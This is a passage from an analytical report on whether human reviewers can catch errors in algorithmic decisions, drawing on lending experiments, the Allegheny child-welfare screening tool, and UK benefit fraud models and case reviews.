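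Part of the problem is the task itself. Agencies adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge when its predictions are wrong, which is harder than making the predictions. Lee and colleagues report that an older experiment by Sele and Chugunova found that human monitors were less likely to step in when the recommendations were least accurate.

Requiring human review can do harm if reviewers cannot catch the errors. The promise of oversight reassures politicians and the public, so an agency can introduce software that it would otherwise have to fix or abandon. It also shifts blame for the software's errors onto the people who use it. After a faulty facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, even though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

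Green finds a contradiction in a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing but not to let it determine the sentence. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have given the same one without the score. But there is no reason to use a score that cannot change any decision, and the court's safeguard does not remove the risk of using one that can.

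Perfect reviewers would not solve every problem, because some systems, like the South African bank check that counted burial money as income, are unjust even when they work as designed.

Green proposes that agencies justify such software before using it. An agency would first ask whether the decision requires judgment about individual circumstances, and whether independent tests show that the software is reliable. Reliable software could make most decisions that need little judgment. If the software is unreliable and the decision needs a lot of judgment, people alone would decide. In mixed cases, people would decide by default, and the agency could add software only if research showed that it improved their decisions.

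The agency would then test reviewers with the software, first laypeople and then its own staff. It would publish the results, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the system. After launch, the agency would keep tracking overrides. Until an agency has evidence of its own, Green would assume that human oversight does not work.

This is a sensible burden of proof, and the Los Angeles project shows it is practical. The researchers there tested law students first and are now planning a year-long trial with the court. But Green's evidence comes mostly from tasks in which people second-guess a forecast, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. The students in the court experiment verified facts in a file, and they did it well. In addition, Green's proposal is for governments, and a private lender has no elected body to ask for approval.

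### Whether better design helps

One could reply to Green that reviewers fail because organisations design their job badly. Green agrees that better design would probably help somewhat, but says that how much is an open question. The newer experiments help to answer part of that question.

**Explanations** seem to help when they give the reviewer something to check. Green cites studies in which explanations did not improve people's use of predictions and sometimes made them trust wrong ones more. In the Commission's experiment, everyone with AI could see how each characteristic affected the grade, but this helped them little. Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over people alone when the AI's output came with an explanation, but those experiments may have differed from the others in other ways. In Los Angeles, a student who read that the last payment was on 4 December 2022 could open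 the page and check the date, while a loan officer who reads that low income reduced an applicant's grade has nothing to look up. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a lending experiment in which overrides helped mainly when evaluators noticed that the algorithm contradicted itself.

Time and a checklist may matter more than the software. In a sample of 92 requests for default judgment, the court rejected none for failing the requirements covered by the audit, although six had major defects. The students without AI, who had a checklist and ten minutes per case instead of about four, spotted 8 of 11 such defects. Adding the assistant raised that to only 9. The comparison is imperfect because the students also knew that researchers were studying them. None of these experiments randomly varied how much time reviewers had.

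**Feedback** to reviewers remains mostly untested. Professionals in the Commission's study complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the AI's had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, recommends giving reviewers data on their performance and possible biases, which the experiment did not try. Benefits agencies could provide this feedback more easily than lenders, which seldom learn whether a refusal was wrong.

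The professionals asked for **guidance on overrides**, and it has to be specific. The EU's AI Act calls for reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that a system's design and the organisation around it can also cause the bias. The Commission's participants knew that the generic AI used gender and nationality, but this awareness did not protect them. The court's list of requirements is closer to useful guidance, because it set out for students what would count as a reason to reject a case. Reviewers could also record their own decision before they see the software's, which Green considers promising, although this would take longer.

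Giving people and software different parts of the job also looks promising. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and software got better results when they divided the work than either did alone. The finding is exploratory, but it fits the case for having loan officers add soft information to the software's data.

The reply to Green therefore holds when a reviewer can verify a fact, but nobody has yet shown that better design makes people good at overruling a repayment forecast based on the same data they see.

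### What laboratory tasks leave out

Green and Chen defend experiments with laypeople as a cheap way to find problems before a system affects anyone, and note that judges and finance professionals share many of laypeople's biases. But effects seen in the laboratory can shrink or disappear in real workplaces. The laypeople in Green and Chen's experiments became more cautious after seeing a score. In a randomised trial by Imai and colleagues, which Lee and colleagues describe, giving judges a pretrial risk score had little overall effect on their decisions.

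Real stakes could make officials more careful than participants in an experiment, or simply more willing to refuse. A participant who wrongly refuses a €4.30 loan in a game does not hear from an angry customer. An official who wrongly approves a grant may have to explain it to a manager, while a wrongful refusal may never be discovered. Studies of child-welfare call screening have found that some staff do notice bad scores when the consequences are serious.

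These experiments also didn't test the effects of fatigue. The Commission's participants made 12 choices, and the law students reviewed 12 cases in one four-hour session that included their training. A court reviewer who spends four minutes on each file would review about 120 in an eight-hour day. Worledge and colleagues warn that people may come to rely on the assistant too much, or too little, after weeks or months of use.

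Employers also shape what reviewers try to achieve. In interviews after the Commission's experiment, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. An experiment that pays people for accurate choices cannot show what they would do if their bonus depended on lending more, or if a supervisor had to sign off on every override. *The Value of Man in AI Man*, a field study of small-business lending, found that judging loan officers on both the number and the quality of their loans made their soft information more valuable, but worsened the effects of mental fatigue and algorithm aversion.

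## Human review inside lending companies

Unlike most participants in experiments, loan officers, the staff who assess applications for a lender, can often get information about an applicant that the software lacks. They also work for an employer who counts their approvals and pays their bonuses. Trials inside lending companies suggest that the extra information improves their overrides of the software, but that these incentives often make the overrides worse.

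### Two experiments with loan evaluators

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, had people and an algorithm evaluate loan applications together. Evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicant, and either saw or did not see the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation. Joint decisions were better than those of people or the algorithm alone, unlike the average in the pooled experiments described earlier. The size of the gain varied between these four conditions.

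The algorithm was already very accurate, so the gain came from correcting a small number of its mistakes. Lu told ASU News that evaluators who saw the algorithm's reasons did not override it much more often, but their overrides were better. They could see when the reasons conflicted. For example, if an explanation counts an applicant's steady deposits in favour of a loan and an unstable income against it, the evaluator has something specific to look into. Evaluators also disagreed with the algorithm simply because they judged applicants differently. Those differences did not improve the joint decisions, and too much disagreement made them worse.

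According to Lu, the overrides reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing wrongful approvals. This is encouraging for applicants, because a lender could also have improved its results by refusing more people.

*1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) reports a two-stage experiment at a large Asian microloan company that varied how much information evaluators had, whether people took part in the decision, and whether the software explained itself. Evaluators did not improve on the software's decisions when they had only more information or only explanations. When they had both, their involvement significantly lowered the default rate and narrowed the gap between men and women. Lu and Zhang think the combination made people reconsider the case, because noticing a new fact led them back to others they had overlooked.

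A list of reasons is therefore not much use to a reviewer who has nothing to compare it with, as the Los Angeles court experiment also suggested. But Zhang and Lu worked on both lending experiments, so the result would be more convincing if other researchers found it at other lenders.

### A lender that brought its officers back

A company in the Chinese province of Zhejiang that lends to small businesses has tried using people alone, software alone and both together to make loan decisions. According to *The Value of Man in AI Man*, loan officers made the decisions from 2016 to 2020, and software made all of them from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then hired experienced officers from other lenders to make the final decisions. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, which limited how much more it could charge risky borrowers. Competition was also pushing it to lend to a wider range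 of businesses, for which soft information probably mattered more.

The software uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company assigns each application at random to an officer, who meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who took the application. The officer then decides and writes down the reasons.

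The researchers studied 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The software had recommended refusing 61% of them. Officers also set more generous terms than the software recommended. The average credit limit was 161,846 yuan (more than $20,000) instead of 126,947, the average interest rate was 14.51% instead of 18.15%, and the average term was about 25 months instead of 17.

The company's average profit was 13,153 yuan per loan, about 9% more than the estimated 12,109 yuan it would have made by following the software. However, officers reduced the profit on 43% of the loans.

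The figure for the software depends on large assumptions. The researchers assumed that borrowers would have defaulted just as often on the software's terms, and that a borrower with half the credit limit would have borrowed half as much. In their worked example, the software recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, the officer allowed 200,000 at 13.8%, and the customer borrowed 100,000. The lender earned 5,933 yuan. The researchers estimate that it would have earned only 3,491 on the software's terms, because they assume the customer would have borrowed 50,000. But the software's limit would have allowed the full 100,000. If the customer had borrowed that much at the higher interest rate, the lender would have earned about 6,980 yuan, more than it earned on the officer's terms.

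The researchers support their assumption by showing that customers with higher limits borrowed more. The average gain from having officers is still uncertain, but the study offers better evidence about when officers do relatively well or badly. The table shows how much the profit added by officers differed between loans with each characteristic and loans without it. Across all loans, officers added an average of about 210 yuan per 100,000 borrowed.

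| Characteristic of the loan | Share of loans | Difference in added profit, per 100,000 yuan borrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Officer wrote long comments | 25% | +370 |
| Comments discussed the prospects of the business | 14% | +220 |
| Comments mentioned support from relatives | 13% | +460 |
| Comments explained a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15% | +440 |
| An existing client or acquaintance recommended the borrower | 34% | +220 |
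| Officer and borrower came from the same province | 5% | −1,000 |
| Application came through staff in a remote area | 13% | −600 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in approvals | 41% | −700 |
| Borrower had loans from other lenders | 38% | −1,470 |
| Officer asked for documents that the software had already processed | 18% | −480 |
| Officer approved the loan in the busiest hours | 26% | −230 |
| Officer approved the loan just before or after a holiday | 5% | −380 |

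The first five rows list signs of soft information. For example, one officer noted that a borrower's debts had grown because of a home renovation that was now finished. The next three rows concern conflicts of interest. Officers may go easy on people from their own province, and they seldom visit remote areas to check on the staff who send in applications. An officer who has fallen behind colleagues may approve weak applications to catch up. The company encourages this competition by showing approvals on a large screen as they happen.

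The researchers treat the next two rows as signs of algorithm aversion and the last two as signs of fatigue. The largest effect is for borrowers with other loans. The researchers argue that software handles these complicated cases better and that officers should have relied on it more. This reading is debatable, because officers could do badly on hard cases even if they trusted the software. The result for shared origins is more convincing, because random assignment made it largely a matter of luck whether a borrower got an officer from the same province.

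These results also depend on assumptions about how much customers would have borrowed. When the researchers assumed that customers would have borrowed the same amount wherever the software's limit allowed it, only six of the twelve differences remained statistically significant, including those for all three conflicts of interest.

In July 2024 the company began to give the default rate on officers' loans the same weight as the number of loans they approved. After this change, shared origins and remote areas reduced profit less, but falling behind colleagues reduced it more.

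The study covers only approved loans, because Chinese data protection law does not let the company keep information about applicants it refuses. The researchers reply that officers rarely refused a loan the software had approved, so the missing cases are mostly ones that both refused. That is a fair answer if the question is how much profit officers add, but it does not address applicants whom the officer and the software both wrongly refused.

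The loans were also thousands of times larger than the average M-Shwari loan, so this lender could afford half-hour meetings that a phone lender could not.

### Applicants who fit no data field

Soft information matters most when the software cannot represent an applicant's situation. For *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 experts, ten of whom worked for lenders, about German consumer loans of up to about €1 million. Banks there typically combine their own data with a credit bureau score and apply fixed rules to produce a traffic-light rating. Green means the front-desk adviser should generally approve the loan, and red means the adviser should reject it. If the system has no clear answer, the rating is yellow and the adviser contacts a risk analyst, who considers further criteria and can decide largely independently of the system.

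The yellow light works much like the referral band in Chow's rule, and it too can miss cases where the system's picture of the applicant is wrong, so somebody has to notice the error. One adviser described a couple in which the husband had accepted severance pay ten months before his pension began. The money was enough to cover the gap, but the system registered him as having no income. The adviser expected the system to reject such an applicant every time, so the case might never turn yellow.

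At another bank, parents on parental leave wanted a home loan. An employee understood their situation and processed the application by hand. Züger and colleagues call this "special case handling" and propose adding it to the nine roles that Crootof and colleagues describe. It requires an employee who talks to the applicant and has permission to depart from the standard process. An online form without a free-text box gives applicants no way to explain their situation. If the bank also has no front-desk staff, they have to find out alone that the form doesn't fit their case.

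Staff can use the same freedom against an applicant. One adviser described colleagues who turned down a sound customer because the bank had once had a default in the same industry. A researcher told the team that some banks will refuse a loan if an employee has a bad feeling about it, even when the figures look good, though this is more common with property loans. It seems hard for an applicant to contest a refusal made on that basis.

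Some front-line staff thought their bank's system was AI, while managers explained that it followed fixed rules. Employees who overestimate a system may be slow to question it. The interviews help explain how the process works, but they don't measure how often analysts are right. Many interviewees were also describing the value of their own profession.

*Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2022) compares a model with loan officers at another Chinese small-business lender. The model was much better at processing hard information, meaning facts that fit into data fields. Officers used only a few of the useful facts and concentrated on obvious signals, such as a large jump in cash flow. They then used these signals as prompts to ask the applicant for soft information. The findings suggest that software could find more of the unusual facts worth asking about, leaving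 officers to question applicants.

Officers' knowledge is also more useful where the data are poor. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested this in trade credit, where a supplier lets a business customer pay later. Of 428 suppliers using the same credit-scoring service, a random half got a slider to raise or lower the software's recommended credit limit. These suppliers ended up with less risky customers overall, but the improvement came entirely from customers that were private firms with neither public accounts nor social media. When competing for a customer, suppliers with the slider took on worse credit risks but gained more future orders.

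The suppliers already did business with their customers and may have known things that the software did not. A phone lender's reviewer never speaks to the applicant and is less likely to have such knowledge, even though a first-time borrower may resemble those obscure firms in having no credit bureau record.

### Whom officers favour

*Generous to Men or Harsh to Women?* (Jung, 2025) tested 720 loan officers from 29 Egyptian microfinance institutions, which make small loans to people banks seldom serve. The officers judged real past applications that Jung had randomly given male or female names. They earned bonuses for approving loans that had been repaid and rejecting ones that had defaulted, and lost money for the opposite choices. Jung also told them that men and women in the sample repaid equally often.

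Loan officers were 6.2% more likely to approve the same application when it had a man's name on it. Most of the gap came from loans that had defaulted, for which officers approved the male version 14.7% more often. For loans that had been repaid, the gap was 1.2%. It was 16.8% for applicants with low credit scores and 0.8% for those with high ones. Officers therefore seem to have been more lenient with weak male applicants than harsh with strong female ones. Male and female officers showed similar bias, while less experienced and less educated officers showed more.

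Telling officers their results on a test of unconscious associations between gender and careers did not appear to reduce the gap. Higher bonuses and penalties closed it, and officers who faced them spent longer on each application. A real lender would struggle to copy this scheme in full. Jung could penalise officers for refusing good applicants only because every loan in the study had a known outcome.

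In a second round, some officers received recommendations from a chatbot built on GPT-4o, an older AI model. Others received recommendations and could also ask the chatbot questions. Both groups made better decisions than officers without the chatbot. Being able to ask questions brought no further improvement, and it allowed gender bias to return. When the chatbot recommended approving a loan that had defaulted, officers who could question it were more likely to agree if the applicant had a man's name. They asked more questions about applications with women's names and argued more with the chatbot when it mistakenly recommended approving them. Officers who saw only the recommendation showed no such pattern.

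This result comes from one part of one experiment and needs to be replicated, but it fits other evidence that people follow advice selectively. It also complicates the case for giving reviewers more explanation and more opportunity to question the software, because officers who question it only about women will catch more of its mistakes about women while missing the same mistakes about men.

*Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (2022) studied evaluators at a micro-lending platform and estimated their gender bias as the difference in approval rates between men and women who would have repaid. The evaluators favoured women, partly out of preference and partly because of their beliefs about repayment. Loan officers elsewhere may favour other groups. Software trained on the evaluators' past decisions inherited their bias, though usually in a weaker form. A lender that replaces its staff with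 a model of their decisions may therefore keep some of their prejudices and lose the chance to ask anyone about them.

Comparing reviewers can help a lender find personal habits like these. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) examined commercial loans for which a scorecard produced a first risk rating and a bank manager set the final one. A model could predict the final rating with more than 95% accuracy, and a small number of managers accounted for many of the exceptions. Those managers may have been rating unusual cases correctly, but their files would be a sensible place to start an audit.

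### Scores as a check on officers or a replacement for them

Credit scores can improve loan officers' work even before anyone sees them. J-PAL's *The Impact of Credit Scores on Lending in Colombia* describes a trial that the economists Paravisini and Schoar reported in 2013. Credit committees at BancaMia, a bank for very small businesses, considered 1,422 applications. They judged 335 without a score and 563 with one. For the other 524, they made a provisional decision, then saw the score and could change their decision.

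Committees without a score reached a decision on 89% of applications. For the rest, they asked for more information or passed the case to a manager. Scores raised the share decided by 4.6 percentage points and cut referrals to managers by almost half, from 4.8% of applications to about 2.5%. Some committees made a provisional decision before seeing the score, and about three-quarters of the increase had already appeared at that stage. They seem to have had enough information already and to have used it better once they knew a score was coming. J-PAL suggests, for example, that a committee member may be less inclined to exaggerate the merits of a friend or relative.

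Defaults also fell, from 9.5% to 8.3%, but this evidence is weaker because the comparison group had so few applications. Committees spent 46 more seconds on each application, on top of an average of less than five minutes.

An African bank let scores replace officers' judgment for many applicants. Gietzen (2017), in *Credit Scoring vs. Expert Judgment*, reports that the bank introduced automated scoring at a random half of its 28 branches from May to August 2015. The other branches kept sending officers to inspect each applicant's business and finances. At the scoring branches, a green light meant approval and a red light meant refusal. Officers still assessed applicants who fell in between or had too little credit history for a score. Staff could override the software with management's approval.

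The quality of the loans did not fall significantly, and Gietzen calculates that the bank's profits rose because scoring was so much cheaper. But the refusal rate was 6 percentage points higher in the scoring branches. They received 14,008 applications during the four-month trial, which means about 840 extra refusals. If scoring had been as good as the officers at predicting who would repay, refusing that many more people should have made the remaining loans safer. It apparently did not, which suggests that some of those 840 people would have repaid, although a small improvement in loan quality could have gone undetected.

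Car loans provide a stronger case for automation. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams published a randomised experiment in 2025 that covered two million American applications, according to CUInsight's *A tale of two intelligences*. Automated underwriting outperformed human underwriters, who tended to underprice loans to win business and were worse at processing complex applications. The suppliers in the slider experiment also sometimes competed for customers, and in both settings competition seems to have made people take on worse risks.

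### What lender profit leaves out

Most of these studies judge officers by profit or defaults because lenders record those. Neither measure shows whether officers treat applicants fairly. In the earlier example of a $50 loan that earns $7.50, a reviewer who prevents one default but wrongly refuses six people who would have repaid still increases the lender's profit by $5. The default would have lost the lender $50, and the six loans would have earned it $45.

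The default rate is even less informative because it also leaves out the lost interest. A reviewer could lower the rate to almost zero by approving only the safest applicants.

Measuring profit can also miss harm to borrowers. The Zhejiang lender recovers nearly all of its principal, partly because its collectors may contact a late borrower's relatives, friends and business partners to shame the borrower into paying. A loan repaid this way can still be profitable, and the study would then count it in the officer's favour.

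Fairer lending is sometimes more profitable. In a simulation without the evaluators' bias, the micro-lending platform approved more men who would repay and earned more. Lenders therefore have a financial reason to correct such errors, though a weaker one when each loan earns very little.

Comparing approval rates among people who would repay is a better test of fairness, but it is incomplete too. The Egyptian officers appeared almost unbiased on this test, with a gap of only 1.2%, because it ignores the weak applicants, among whom they favoured men. It also measures only differences between groups, so a lender that refused half the creditworthy men and half the creditworthy women who applied would pass.

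## Human review in the triage of public services

Triage means sorting cases by urgency or risk to decide which ones get staff attention, and in what order. Lenders mostly use software to decide applications. Public agencies also use it earlier, to choose whose benefit claim staff will check or which family a social worker will visit. Even if people make every decision after that, the software has already influenced who faces an investigation and who gets help first.

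Triage is hard to appeal because the agency has not yet refused anything. A claimant selected for a check officially still has her benefit, even if she spends weeks looking for old documents. If a hotline worker sets aside a report that a child is in danger, the child will probably never know that anyone called. Triage can therefore be a form of unnoticed automation, even in an agency where staff make all the final decisions.

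Staff time is limited, so moving one case up the queue moves another down. A wrong score can therefore harm both the family that gets a needless visit and the family whose case waits.

### A hotline with some wrong scores

In August 2016 Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, began giving its child-protection hotline staff a risk score to help them decide which calls to investigate. The score comes from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records on welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health. One model estimates the chance that authorities will place a child outside the home, and another the chance of a further call about the child. The tool converts each estimate to a number from 1 to 20 and shows the call worker the highest number for any child in the case.

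A call with a placement score of 18 or more gets a "mandatory screen-in" label. Call workers can still decide not to investigate, but they need a supervisor's approval. They don't need approval to investigate a call with a low score.

Some time after the launch, it emerged that database queries had been returning zeros for facts that the county did hold. Most of the scores staff saw were right or nearly right, but some were too high and others too low, in some cases by more than 12 points. The fault created a rare natural experiment, because it would be unethical to show hotline staff wrong scores on purpose. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made up to December 2017. They excluded calls that staff had to investigate by law, such as those about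 sexual abuse, and calls about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 calls.

Workers investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the launch, probably because the agency had no capacity for more. But after the launch they investigated more of the highest-risk calls and fewer of the others, so the tool influenced them. The table shows how often they investigated different groups of calls.

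| Calls | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Correct score called for the label, before the launch | 58% |
| Correct score called for the label, after the launch | 71% |
| Screen showed the label | 66% |
| Screen showed the label by mistake | 57% |
| Screen showed 11 to 15, correct score was higher | Almost 60% |
| Screen showed 11 to 15, all others | About 30% |

With a supervisor's agreement, workers set aside about a third of the labeled calls, and 43% of those labeled by mistake. They also investigated around 30% of the calls with the lowest displayed scores. Among calls that should have been labeled, the displayed score made almost no difference to whether workers investigated.

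A correctly calculated score is only a forecast, so agreeing with it does not prove that the workers were right. The investigations provide some further evidence that they were. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose displayed scores were too low, compared with 15% of the rest. There is no similar check on the calls that workers set aside.

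Workers were less successful when scores were too high. Outside the top band, they investigated these calls about as often as other calls with the same displayed score. They investigated 57% of the calls labelled by mistake, compared with 45% of calls overall. Many of these families' correct scores were probably fairly high too, but some families may have been visited needlessly because workers needed a supervisor's approval to set the call aside. A county might accept some needless visits to avoid missing a child in danger, but the approval rule discourages overrides only when workers want to set a call aside.

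The researchers found no sign that differences in overrides were adding to racial disparities. After the launch, workers investigated slightly fewer calls about Black children and slightly more about white children.

### What the call workers had besides the score

De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to other information was a key reason for these results. Workers heard the allegation and could open the county's records themselves. When the tool wrongly counted a family's past contact with child services as zero, the correct history was still in the system. Workers also had time to check the records and had learned to read them before the tool existed. The study cannot show how much each factor mattered, or whether staff hired later, who have always worked with a score, would do as well.

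The workers may have corrected for the fault without noticing it. The tool displayed a score but none of the facts behind it. The researchers suggest that displaying those facts could have exposed the problem, but could also have discouraged workers from opening the original records. Staff can make good decisions case by case while the fault continues, so an agency also needs somebody to look for patterns in overrides.

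Another child-welfare tool, the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, is a questionnaire that more than 30 US states have adopted. In *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, Saxena, Repaci and colleagues (2022) compared caseworkers' answers on it with their notes. In almost a third of the cases where the notes described an unsafe home, the form recorded no risk from it. The same caseworkers wrote both, sometimes at different times, so neither can reliably be used to check the other. Parents' cooperation with the agency, which depends partly on how they get on with the caseworker, was one of the strongest predictors of the overall risk rating. Agencies have built newer algorithms on data from such forms, and a reviewer who reads only the score misses what is in the notes.

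### An audited model whose reviewers do not see the score

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to score requests for benefit advances for risk of fraud, but hides the score from the caseworkers who review them. The advances are for new claimants of Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. They cover bills until the first regular payment, and claimants later repay them. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), the model has been in use since May 2022. If a score is above the threshold, the department holds the payment until a caseworker has reviewed the request.

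Caseworkers receive a mixture of high-scoring and randomly chosen requests without knowing which ones the model selected, so they cannot simply defer to a high score. The department can also compare the two groups, and it found the model about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk.

The department published its first detailed fairness results in July 2025. The model referred claimants aged 45 and over more often than their rate of confirmed fraud justified. The department also reported a disparity for non-UK nationals, but that evidence is harder to interpret. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, quotes the department's finding that caseworkers rejected the same proportion of referred requests from UK and non-UK nationals. Although the model referred non-UK nationals more often, those referrals were, on average, just as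 accurate.

The audit covered only age, one of the nine characteristics that British equality law protects. Too few referred claimants had answered the optional questionnaire about the other eight. The results therefore cannot show whether the model treats people differently by race or disability.

Caseworkers can approve a legitimate request, and the median delay was one day. They cannot undo the referral, so the claimant still has to find extra evidence while short of money. They also have little chance to catch fraud that the model misses, because the department approves many other requests automatically. In Allegheny, staff were best at correcting scores that were too low.

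The direct savings have been small. DWP told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that the model had saved less than £5 million over three years, because staff reviewed and rejected about 7,000 requests. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* reports that the department paid out 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in 2024–25 alone. DWP says its wider controls prevented much more fraud. It has no separate figure for the model's cost, so it is unclear whether the savings cover it.

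Outsiders can check only part of this. Trendall found that the department had withheld details in 17 fields of the model's official transparency record, saying they could help fraudsters. IMA (2026), a watchdog for EU citizens' rights, concluded from classified data that the model does not use nationality as a risk factor, but it could not publish the details. That is some reassurance, although a model that does not use nationality can still refer more foreigners if other facts about them differ.

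### Choosing whose Universal Credit to review

The department also checks the claims of people who already receive Universal Credit, through a programme called Targeted Case Review. Simple automated rules select most of the claims, and some come from a random sample. An agent looks through the claim, asks for evidence, interviews the claimant by phone and decides whether the payments are correct. Claimants have two weeks to send the evidence, and the department can suspend their payments if they miss the deadline. Agents at an outside company, TP, do some of the reviews but must pass entitlement decisions to the department's staff.

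In November 2026 the department disclosed that it was testing a machine-learning model to help choose these claims. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that Sarah Healey, the department's permanent secretary, described the model as a way for officials to prioritise cases and said the department would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected. A spokesperson said staff would always make the decisions on selected cases, and that the reviews had already saved £1.7 billion.

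A month earlier, a member of Parliament had asked how many claims such models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals had proved right, and how the rates differed between groups. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) gives the minister's answer that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The word "directly" matters because an agent who suspects fraud during a Targeted Case Review can pass the claim to the counter-fraud team, so a model that chooses claims for review would also influence who is investigated.

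The claim that staff make the payment decisions is credible, and the reviews are more than nominal. The National Audit Office reports that each agent completed an average of only 1.07 reviews a day in 2024–25. But the agent decides only after the claimant has been through the review, so having a human decide does much more to protect her payments than to protect her from the review itself.

### The 21% figure

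Critics argue that most of these reviews are unnecessary. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group at York Law School, points out that only 21% find an error. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) gives a matching count of 243,600 incorrect claims, including underpaid ones, among 1,149,940 reviews up to March 2025. About 906,000 reviews found nothing wrong.

The share of reviews that found an error fell from 32% in the first year to 20% in 2024–25, as the programme expanded. In a separate random sample, which the department uses to estimate fraud and error nationally, 24% of claims were wrong. The lower rate in the reviews does not show that the targeting is worse than choosing claims by chance, because the random sample includes errors as small as 10p, while reviewers look for larger ones. The department could make a fairer comparison with the claims it selects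 at random within the programme.

A review that finds no error can still be worthwhile, since the department cannot know in advance that a claim is correct. But a better model could reduce the number of these reviews. In 2024–25 staff did 923,630 reviews and found 187,800 incorrect claims. If the share with errors had been 24%, as the department had expected, staff could have found the same number while doing about 141,000 fewer reviews of correct claims. If they had still done 923,630 reviews, only about 34,000 fewer would have been of correct claims. Most of the benefit to claimants would therefore depend on the department doing fewer reviews, but it is under pressure to do more to meet its target of saving £13.6 billion by March 2030.

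### Stress and secrecy

Tomlinson, Kasoulide and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Case Reviews*, accept that risk assessment can be a reasonable way to direct resources, but call targeted case reviews "unavoidably intrusive and burdensome". Polish Express reports in *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP* that claimants often have to find documents several years old and do not understand why the Department for Work and Pensions is checking them. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, interviewed 22 people who had been through a review and concluded that their accounts raised significant questions about whether the process was fair. These interviews can identify problems, but 22 people are too few to show how common the problems are.

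Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes the case of a 64-year-old woman in Bristol whom it calls Jane. A review that began in August 2024 ended with a demand for nearly £2,000. A complaints body later found that the DWP had given her wrong advice about service charges, one of the subjects of the review. Her doctor warned the DWP that she was at risk of suicide. It nevertheless started another review less than three months after the first ended, although it should have waited at least six. It apologised, then restarted that review in March 2026 and opened another in November.

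The Independent Case Examiner, which handles complaints about the department, found that it had failed to follow up on Jane's repeated requests to speak to its welfare team, and recommended an apology and £100. On the same day, the department told Jane that it would not review her again. It could evidently exempt a claimant, but it did so only after two years of reviews and complaints. The share of reviews that find an error cannot measure the harm reviews do, because Jane's first review found an overpayment and would count as a success in the department's figures.

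The department says some of the model's criteria must stay confidential to protect the benefit system. Critics reply that secrecy also hides bias. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* says that internal tests of the department's tools, including several pilots, found disparities by age, nationality, relationship status and reported illness. These results concern other models, so they do not prove the new one is biased, but they are a good reason to publish its results before using it widely.

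The Administrative Fairness Lab wants the department to review each person at most once a year, explain the reasons better and ask for fewer documents. None of this requires publishing the formula. For example, the department could tell a claimant that it wants to check her savings or rent without revealing which facts raised her score.

### Where people can correct the sorting

Staff in all three systems have real power over individual cases, but they enter at different points.

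| | Allegheny hotline | Universal Credit advances | Targeted Case Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses cases for a closer look | Call worker, who needs approval to set aside the highest scores | Model, alongside other checks | Automated rules, with a model on trial |
| What staff can consult | The call, county records and the score | Relevant information about the request, without the score | The claim, the claimant's documents and a phone interview |
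| What happens to cases the software ranks low | A call worker still considers them | Many get automatic approval | No review, unless the random sample includes them |

The Allegheny workers considered every call, including those the tool ranked low, so they could correct the sorting. The British caseworkers and agents can correct the result for someone the software has selected, but by then the claimant has already had to produce evidence. Staff will never see most of the people the software passed over.

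Independent information seems just as important. The Allegheny workers could compare a score with the records behind it, whereas the South African staff who handled complaints about the bank check looked only at whether the sum was right. Information also has to reach someone who can act on it. The British department had a doctor's warning about Jane but kept opening reviews.

Time and experience probably help too, though there is less evidence for this. The Allegheny workers had both. The British agents have plenty of time, but that does not help a claimant who should not have been selected. No one has tested these conditions separately, and the Allegheny evidence covers only one county in the first 17 months of using its tool.

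The British department could involve a person in selecting claims for review at little extra cost. Before asking for evidence, its agents already check whether each claim is within the programme's scope and whether the claimant has complex needs. If they could also cancel a review at that stage and record why, some claimants would avoid a needless check, and the department would learn which of the model's selections its staff considered mistakes.

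## Benefit systems that refused or charged people without recourse

British claimants usually keep their Universal Credit while staff review their claims. In South Africa, Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands, agencies stopped payments or demanded money first and left people to prove the agencies wrong, which most had no practical way to do.

### South Africa's online form and bank check

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant took online applications from the start because of the pandemic. In April 2022, new regulations made the online form the only way to apply and cut the income limit from R595 to R350 a month (Twala, 2025, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*). Between March and April, applications fell from more than 15.8 million to just over 8.1 million, and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. A court challenge by the civil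 society group Black Sash led to a settlement that raised the limit to R624, where it has stayed since August 2022.

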